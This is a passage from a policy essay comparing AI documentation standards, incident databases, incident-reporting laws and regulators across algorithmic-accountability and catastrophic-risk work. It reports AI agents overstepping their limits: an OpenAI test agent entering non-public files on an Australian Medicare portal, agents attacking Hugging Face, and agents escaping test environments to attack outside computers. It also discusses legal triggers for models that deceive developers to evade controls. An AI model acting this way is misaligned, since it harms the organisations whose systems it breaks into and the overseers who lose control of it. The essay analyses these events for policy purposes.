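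- The freedom to start without asking. An outsider can still test a released chatbot the way Buolamwini and Gebru tested face software, but not a model that exists only inside a laboratory.

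## Whether documentation standards carry over

The influence of documentation standards is easier to trace than that of auditing. It runs from two 2018 papers, through a 2023 OpenAI footnote, to a California statute that mentions model cards.

### Datasheets and model cards

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the data used to train and test models. Their questions cover a data set from the reason for creating it to its maintenance, including who paid for it, whether it identifies groups of people and in what proportions, whether those people consented and can withdraw, and how much the crowdworkers earned. The researchers worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They opposed automating the form because they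 wanted the people filling it in to think about their choices, preferably before collecting any data.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document to accompany a trained model. It has nine sections, including intended use, training data, ethical considerations and caveats. The most important section reports how well the model works for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. The paper illustrates why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court found no discrimination against Black women because the company hired both women and Black people, but it hired white women as secretaries and Black men for its factories.

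One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a tool that Google's sister company Jigsaw built to detect abusive comments. The tool is meant to help human moderators, and the card rules out fully automated moderation. To test the tool, the developers put different identity words into the same template sentences. The first version performed badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", while the fifth version performed more evenly across groups.

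Gebru was an author of both papers and Raji of the second, so people who had audited systems for bias did create this part of the infrastructure. But they did so mostly with colleagues at Microsoft and Google, so it came largely out of company research departments.

Datasheets were mainly for data set creators and users, although the datasheets paper also mentions policymakers and consumer advocates. Model cards were for a longer list of readers, including people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than affected people.

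Ordinary developers fill in the technical parts of model cards more often than the cautionary ones. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture and gave evaluation metrics, but only about 60% listed uses the model was not meant for.

### From model card to system card

A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with GPT-4 in 2023, states that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards". "Inspiration" is a loose word, but the company's own account is better evidence of where the form came from than a similar layout. OpenAI also widened the subject from the model to the system around it, including use policies, access controls and monitoring. It consulted more than 50 experts. The risks it described included advice on planning attacks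 as well as societal biases, so the document would have been useful to both present-harms advocates and biosecurity specialists.

Later system cards often describe less of the system than their name implies. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most concentrate on the model and leave out the controls around it, such as user authentication, logging and security patch status. Only a few record failures after release. These gaps hinder work on both algorithmic accountability and catastrophic risk, because biased decisions and cyberattacks both depend on how the model is connected to everything around it.

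### The duties in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires two kinds of document. One is a safety framework, which large frontier developers must publish under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using models in-house. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

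The other document is a transparency report, which any frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A company can comply by putting the required information in "a system card or model card." Legislators therefore attached the duty to a document that companies were already producing.

The framework, by contrast, grew out of voluntary corporate commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of these commitments into public accountability. They are closely related to the if-then commitments that Karnofsky defends. An analysis for the California Assembly adds that the bill was meant to carry out the recommendations of a working group that the governor convened after vetoing SB 1047. The law therefore combines a form of documentation from the accountability field with a kind of commitment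 from the safety field.

The law's supporters were also a mixed group, including civil society groups, labour organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly. Arnold and Toner had hoped for roughly this alliance a year earlier, and it won a disclosure law. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since also enacted frontier laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

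The table compares the model card for Jigsaw's comment classifier with the minimum California has required of large frontier developers since January 2026. Companies may publish more.

| Field | Model card for the comment classifier (2018) | Minimum for a frontier system card under SB 53 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments; not for fully automated moderation | Intended uses, plus general restrictions or conditions |
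| Results by group | Separate results for comments that mention frequently attacked groups | None |
| Capability tests | How well the tool separates abusive from harmless comments | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
| Safeguards | No separate field; a note that the tool ignores a user's history, for privacy | Other steps the company took to follow its safety framework |
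| Outside testing | No field | How far third-party evaluators were involved |

Statements of intended use have carried over almost unchanged, as have some administrative details, such as the model's date and contact information for its developers. Assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators are new.

Reporting results by group did not carry over into the legal minimum, although companies can still do it. One practical reason is that a general-purpose model has no single task on which to compare error rates. But a developer could still ask the model to rank identical CVs under different names and publish the result. The requirement is missing because the law's subject is catastrophic risk, and a legislature could add it in one line.

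The European Union's version has a narrower readership. The European Commission publishes a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all such developers, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Under the transparency chapter, signatories fill in a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build products on the model. No items are marked for people affected by the model's decisions, such as rejected job applicants. The companies receive their items without asking, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs and state a legal basis and a purpose.

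The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Rishi Bommasani as vice-chair of the group behind its transparency chapter. He is also an author of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which regularly scores AI companies and names *Datasheets for Datasets* among the research behind its criteria. This links the code to the accountability field, but only indirectly, because it doesn't show where each item in the form came from.

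Datasheets have a closer public counterpart in another part of the AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and failed only Microsoft's, for its Phi model. In March 2026 they reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Small teams had published theirs, so difficulty is a poor excuse. The FAccT conference accepted the research, so accountability researchers are already checking frontier developers' paperwork, even where they cannot test the models.

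### What companies disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. A company's score is the number of items on which it has disclosed enough. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team collected the information, partly with AI agents, and checked every item by hand.

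The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

The fall is hard to interpret because the team replaced the old criteria in 2025, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing, and added companies such as xAI. The 2024 score had risen largely because companies could report previously unpublished information to the index. Of the six returning companies whose losses the team lists, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, which the new criteria alone might explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, with Meta and Mistral together accounting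 for more than two thirds of the combined loss. Mistral was one of six companies that sent no report in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. The 2026 AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey, still gives the fall from 58 to 40 as the current result, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

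The list of criteria is at least as relevant to the shared-capacity view as the scores are. It covers how a company pays the workers who label its data and how it prevents theft of its models, as well as water use, risk thresholds, whistleblowers and legal protection for outside testers. One team can evidently collect all this with one method. But none of the 100 items is devoted to results by group, the part of the model card that its inventors cared about most.

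### Documents that nobody has checked

The obvious objection is that a developer writes its own card and can leave out whatever looks bad. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets, say that a datasheet is not proof of what a data set contains. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, write that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it, and that standardising cards enough to prevent misleading ones seemed unlikely in the near term. They recommended using third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

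The index gives the objection some support. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that these evaluations often lacked the detail needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score may mean only that the model had seen the answers.

An auditor needs a written claim to check. Accountants examine statements that the company has prepared, and METR could review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk only because Anthropic had written one. SB 53 gives such claims some legal force by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may black out trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.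 *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, presents this as a bargain in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies verify it.

Verification is much less developed. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly, 2025). The publication duties that became law require large developers only to summarise how far outsiders were involved. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Auditors at a company covered by SB 53 will be able to compare its conduct with its published framework.

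Readers of a developer's plan may not find much in it that could turn out to be false. The Assembly's analysts noted that the bill set no particular standards for these plans and only required a developer to explain whether and how it handled certain risks. A company that must keep the promises in its plan has a reason to promise little. The old model card was easier to check, because anyone with access to Jigsaw's classifier could rerun the template sentences and see whether the published results held up. An outsider has nothing to rerun when a company states that it assessed a risk and found it acceptable. Where the test questions are too dangerous to publish, only auditors bound to secrecy could rerun them.

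An auditor who starts from the developer's claims can also miss whatever the developer never considered. Buolamwini and Gebru chose on their own to test how accurate Microsoft's and IBM's systems were for darker-skinned women, before either company had published a figure. The model card then made accuracy for different groups a standard heading, so readers could see if a company left it blank.

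## Whether incident reporting carries over

For most of the past decade, the only systematic records of AI failures were public databases, which volunteers built from news stories. Legislators have since begun requiring frontier developers to report certain events privately to a government office.

### How the AI Incident Database works

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, described the design of the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI incident reports. He argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no shared record of its failures.

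Anyone can submit a link to a public account of a failure from a newspaper, trade magazine or academic journal. Editors review the submission and file it under a numbered incident, which may include many reports. In 2020, incident 3, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8, had 18. McGregor wanted several accounts of each event because people often disagree about what happened. In the Boeing case, they disagreed about how much to blame the technology or the humans. He left the incidents untitled because the facts change and he expected companies and non-profits to struggle to agree on wording.

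McGregor expected product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers to use the database. A manager planning a video service for children should find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation should find the case of a man arrested after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". McGregor does not list people harmed by AI as users. He meant the database mainly to help companies learn, although he adds that a public record makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

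By September 2024 the AI Incident Database had more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, submitted by 96 named people, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) counted 874 separate incidents in January 2025, including one in which an automated personnel system fired workers without human oversight.

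According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), each record concerns an AI system implicated in "causing, or nearly causing, harm", so near misses count as incidents. The editors can treat a new event as a "variant" of an old incident if its causes and harms closely resemble those of the old one, so the number of incidents is not a count of everything that went wrong.

The database is not a reliable measure of trends either. McGregor hoped that researchers could use it to show how the rate of incidents in policing was changing, but a rise might mean that police forces were using more AI, or only that reporters had become more interested. When they rely on the press, both camps also miss failures that nobody outside a company has noticed, such as an unfair rejection or a model misbehaving inside a laboratory.

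### What the database borrowed

McGregor took his main inspiration from aviation, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life and an incident substantially raises the risk of one. If the crew quickly put out a small fire in the cockpit, that is an incident, but if the fire burns one of them first, it is an accident. Aviation's "incident" is close to what AI researchers call a near miss. McGregor reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and partly credits the industry's study of its own failures. Safety equipment and training also improved over those decades, so the figure can't show how much studying failures contributed.

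In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, and other people build severity scores and research on top of it. McGregor copied this arrangement for the AI Incident Database. A fairness group can label incidents that involve racial bias while a consultancy labels the same incidents by industry, and neither needs the other's approval. A biosecurity group could add its own labels too. For the shared-capacity view, this is probably the database's best feature, because the two camps can use one record without agreeing on what matters in it.

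The design also suited the database's host, the Partnership on AI. Technology companies fund the Partnership, and its board is split between companies and civil society groups. In 2018 its members considered endorsing a Google project to reduce bias in image recognition, but they could not agree because some doubted that computer vision should be improved at all for use on people. McGregor's database avoids such disputes by leaving analysis to whoever wants to add it.

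But McGregor could not copy the parts of aviation safety that depend on legal power. Aviation records draw on flight data and expert investigations, while his editors had to rely on published accounts. Arnold and Toner wanted to close this gap with a government system that has powers to investigate. *Lessons for Editors* thanks both for their part in years of discussion about how to record incidents, so they knew the volunteer system well.

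Present-harms advocates supplied much of the subject matter. In 2020, a search for "facial recognition" returned 89 reports and one for "policing" returned 14 incidents. The organisers were more mixed. McGregor listed his affiliations as the Partnership, the XPRIZE Foundation and the company Syntiant, and he thanked Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warning about uncontrollable AI, for helping to collect incidents. Premise 2, that present-harms advocates built much of the infrastructure, is therefore only partly true of incident databases.

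There is better evidence here that people and data have moved between the fields. McGregor co-wrote the frontier auditing proposal with Brundage and colleagues, and they checked its risk categories against the database's 300 latest incidents. This check could show whether the categories covered failures that reporters had already written about, but not whether they covered a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

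### The OECD monitor and the definition of an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own AI incident monitor, which uses software to find and sort news articles. It therefore depends less on volunteers who submit links, but just as much on the press.

The OECD's definition of an incident is also narrower. The European Commission (2025) quotes it in draft guidelines on reporting. An event counts if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

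- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that almost caused harm does not meet this definition. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition, as safety scientists commonly do. Two databases that use different definitions can therefore give different totals for the same year, even if both are accurate.

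### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover, or soon will cover, incident reporting by frontier developers. California's are in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York's are in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed in its final version in March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU's AI Act sets a general duty, which *Recital 115* explains, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for meeting it. Georgetown's CSET points out that the code is voluntary.

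| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm on a catastrophic scale; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Only the deception trigger |
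| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours in urgent cases | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Only the deception trigger |
| AI Act | A serious incident that the development or use of a model causes | "Without undue delay" | European Commission and national authorities | No duty to publish | No separate duty |
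| Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively, from awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No duty to publish | Patterns of near misses, if connected to a serious incident |

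The American triggers omit some events that most safety researchers would want to know about. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The first trigger in SB 53 would not apply to the theft if nobody was hurt. Under the European code, the same theft would be a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due in five days.

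California's legislators chose this narrow scope. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists several amendments that addressed opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The deception trigger still has no harm requirement, so both American laws cover one important kind of near miss.

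The European code is also closer to what present-harms advocates need than either American law, neither of which has a category for discrimination. The code's 15-day category includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a frontier model used for recruitment led to unlawful discrimination, its developer might have to report that to the same office that would receive reports of cyberattacks. The AI Act puts a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The legal term "serious incident" covers harms that both camps care about, and the code's categories closely resemble the OECD's.

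Companies that sign the code agree to look for serious incidents in public incident databases, media reports, social media posts and research papers, as well as in their own monitoring. A developer can therefore learn of an event it has a duty to report from a record that volunteers compiled for product managers.

People moved between the fields in California too. One of SB 53's three sponsors was Encode Justice, a youth group that began by opposing risk-scoring algorithms in bail decisions. This is some evidence for the shared-capacity view, although the bill's definitions are narrower than present-harms advocates would have written.

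### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

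Most of the detailed timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reviews them. The breach happened in the early hours of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 18 June | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |
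| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where members of the public report security flaws; the email goes unnoticed that day |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team, in its daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Technology executives at Services Australia |
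| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator |
| 24 September | The public |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the source of the Signals Directorate date, dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a day earlier than the latest date in the documents. It reports 84 days between the breach and the email. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, OpenAI said it spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox unacceptable.

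The choice of mailbox shows that a borrowed procedure can fit badly. Cybersecurity researchers routinely email an address like that one to discreetly report a flaw in somebody else's system. OpenAI's message was about a "security vulnerability", as if the company had only noticed a flaw, when its own agent had used the flaw to get in. A procedure for incidents rather than flaws would have sent the message to somebody who could treat it as urgent.

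#### What each system would have recorded

A press-based database could have recorded the case on 24 September at the earliest. Albanese announced it in New York on the evening of 23 September, when it was already Thursday the 24th in Australia, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported it on the 24th. By then 98 days had passed since the breach, and OpenAI had known about it for about six weeks. Once the case was public, though, the database's method would have worked well, because editors could have filed OpenAI's account and the prime minister's under one number and added the parliamentary documents in November.

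The legal reporting periods could have started much earlier, but only if the event had met each law's definition. The dates below assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Did the event qualify? | Start of the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 12 August | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | Almost certainly not, and the law was not yet in force | 12 August, or earlier if OpenAI already had reason to believe it | 15 August |
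| AI Act | Unclear | On learning of the incident | No fixed date |
| Code of Practice | Arguably, as a cybersecurity breach | 12 August, or earlier on reasonable suspicion | 17 August |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The Medicare breach fell far short of either threshold. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the loss-of-control trigger. The deception trigger applies when a model deceives its own developer. The agent got past the Australian government's controls, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it also deceived OpenAI.

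The European code is harder to apply. Its five-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have fallen on 17 August, more than three weeks before the email to Services Australia. OpenAI might have argued that the breach was not "serious". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor", and Albanese described the portal as non-sensitive. The agent was also an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, but the code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so this would not by itself have excluded the case. It is less clear whether the AI Office would want a report about a breach of a website outside the EU.

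OpenAI's explanation for the delay would have been a weak defence under the code. A company has to report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a serious breach, and if it lacks some of the details, it records that they are missing. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. New York's "reasonable belief" standard has a similar effect. California's deadline runs from discovery, but its law does not explain how sure a developer must be before it has discovered an incident.

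These deadlines start only when someone at the company notices or suspects an incident. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach, and found it only in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A deadline that starts with discovery gives a company no reason to search its logs sooner, so a reporting duty also needs a duty to monitor.

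Even a report filed on time would not have gone directly to Australia. Reports go to state offices under the American laws and to Brussels under the European code. California may share a report with its legislature and governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with other governmental entities, which might include a foreign one. None of the rules in the first table requires a company to tell the organisation whose system its model broke into, except perhaps when lives are in imminent danger. Australia was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

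Data-protection laws already require companies to tell people about some leaks of their personal data. A duty to notify the affected party could help both a rejected applicant and a hacked agency, and it looks like one of the easier measures for the algorithmic accountability and catastrophic risk camps to share.

### Near misses

Incident reporting carries over least well where the two groups need different things from it. Bias researchers can study the many harms that have already happened. People trying to prevent the worst catastrophes cannot wait for them to happen, so they have to learn from events that caused little or no harm. The Medicare breach did little harm, but it was a useful warning because an agent under test had entered a real government system without permission, and neither its developer nor the government noticed at the time.

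The AI Incident Database defines incidents broadly enough to include near misses, but its editors can record them only after somebody has made them public. The American laws apply to the companies, where near misses first come to light, but their definitions leave most near misses out. The European code covers more serious events, but it covers near misses only when a pattern of them seems connected to a serious incident. So no current system reliably collects near misses, the events that matter most for catastrophic risk.

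A legislature could drop the harm requirement, as aviation does for incidents, but it would then have to decide which events must be reported. Developers run agents billions of times, and an office that received a report of every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file would soon stop reading them. The law could instead require a report only when a developer's AI agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company. That rule would have covered the Medicare case whether or not anyone thought the damage serious.

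Companies will also worry that a report could be used against them. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The commentary adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. In Australia, the government's taskforce was to consider whether OpenAI's agent had broken the law and whether to refer the case to the police. An investigation may well be justified, but a company that expects one has less reason to volunteer a near miss that nobody else knows about.

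Confidentiality is the usual way to encourage candour, and California offers strong protection. Developers and the public submit reports through a secure portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Present-harms advocates lose the most from this, since their influence has depended on publicity. Outsiders will see only an anonymised summary, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. There are so few frontier developers that Cal OES may have to omit most of the detail to keep a company anonymous, which would leave the database's editors little to record.

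## Whether regulators can use one capacity for both

An incident report does little good if nobody in the office that receives it understands it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022) addressed this problem. Britain has dozens of regulators, for fields such as banking, medicines and broadcasting, and many were encountering AI at once. The paper proposed a common hub where they could pool their knowledge instead of each building it alone. This was an argument for sharing between sectors. Governments had not yet set up bodies to test frontier models, so the paper leaves open whether an expert who helps a bank regulator with credit scores could also help judge a model's skill at hacking.

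Regulator capacity consists of staff, skills, money, legal powers and access, and some of these are easier than others to share between algorithmic accountability and catastrophic AI risk. Using a legal power doesn't use it up, so an agency that demands documents from a food-delivery firm can also demand them from a frontier developer under the same statute. But a lawyer reading the delivery firm's documents can't read the developer's at the same time, and money spent on one case can't be spent on the other. A legislature can therefore assign both jobs to one agency without making it able to do both.

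### General regulators and testing bodies

Two of the four bodies in this table are general regulators with legal powers. The other two mainly test models and have no power to make a developer do anything.

| Body | What it covers | Powers over developers | How it gets to see a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy | Can compel documents and testimony, and sue | Legal demands, usually after something has gone wrong |
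| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Can demand documents, test models and seek their withdrawal; the European Commission can fine | A legal right under the AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Serious AI risks with security implications | None | Agreement with the developer |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Safety and capability tests of advanced models, and guidance | None | Agreement with the developer |

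The AI Office has the best combination of powers and access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for the source code. Fines, available since August 2026, can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could use the same powers to investigate discrimination or cyberattacks. However, national authorities supervise most hiring tools, so a rejected applicant would often have to complain to a different body from the one that can examine the underlying model.

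The testing bodies have moved away from everyday harms. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, also began as an AI Safety Institute and is now on its third name. *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes the American institute's first renaming as part of a federal shift from AI safety to AI security. Governments made these choices for political reasons, and nothing about testing prevents one institute from employing both bias and biosecurity specialists. NIST, CAISSI's parent, has tested face recognition for years, and its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) still describes its work in general terms as research, testing, guidelines and standards.

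Money is the clearest constraint. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish from late 2026, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues estimated that their lightest audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so CAISSI's whole budget would buy between 16 and 33 such audits a year and leave nothing for writing standards. Continuous monitoring, at several million dollars per developer, would use up the budget after two or three companies. CAISSI couldn't take on hiring tools as well with so little money, however transferable the skills might be.

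CAISI has also lost staff. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has run the center as acting director. Specialists are easy to lose because they can usually earn more at the companies they test.

Independence is a problem too. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, says the administration planned in October to have three senior CAISSI officials report to two White House officials. One reason given was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, CAISSI's home. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

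In August, Congress started asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside into walls, publish the results and set national standards. If a testing body doesn't publish its results, it can't help journalists, courts or state regulators with either kind of risk.

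Federal access to frontier models is equally fragile. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up the first federal review of these models. According to Liu, companies may choose to submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. So the federal body with the relevant skills has no right to see a model. Another federal body can legally demand information but has to find the skills elsewhere.

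### The Trade Commission's probe

The FTC's investigation of AI developers is the best available test of whether a general regulator can act on frontier safety. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened it in the summer of 2026. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

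On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for information on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). An FTC spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A senior official had told Reuters that the inquiry covers the whole industry, including METR, the non-profit that both companies had used to analyse their incidents. By early November the FTC had announced no action against anyone.

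None of this required a new law. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used that authority against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Advertising safeguards that a company doesn't have fits the term "deceptive", which is one reason the marketing materials matter. It also gives a second use to the safety documents that California requires developers to publish, because federal lawyers can compare them with what the company did.

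"Unfair" is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that countervailing benefits don't outweigh. If a developer's way of testing agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the expected harm may be enormous, but the injury isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense.

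In a 2016 data-security decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC held that a large enough potential injury can make a practice unfair even if the injury is unlikely. A federal appeals court threw out the resulting order in 2018 on the separate ground that it required a reasonable security programme without specifying what LabMD had to do. An order telling a frontier developer to test its agents "reasonably" could fail for the same reason.

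A specialised body could supply the missing detail. Two days after the FTC's demands went out, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of them, including strict limits on which networks an agent can reach, ways to shut it down quickly, and independent external auditors. The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, and defines near misses separately. An FTC lawyer could use these as a benchmark for reasonable care, much as data-security cases rely on common industry practice.

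The lawyers also need technical help to apply the definition. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, some of the summer's attacks may not count as control incidents under the agencies' definition, but the companies that gave the instructions would be more clearly to blame. Otherwise, the companies have a control problem that better instructions won't fix. Determining which is true requires someone who can read thousands of pages of agent logs, and few bias auditors or consumer lawyers have done that.

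The FTC also used its compulsory powers on everyday harms. On 28 October, two days after the demand for Anthropic's executives, it ordered nine companies in the airline, ride-hailing, food-delivery and retail industries to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the companies must also say which gig workers see which job offers and which jobs the software hides from them. These questions are close to those a present-harms advocate would ask. The companies have 45 days to answer.

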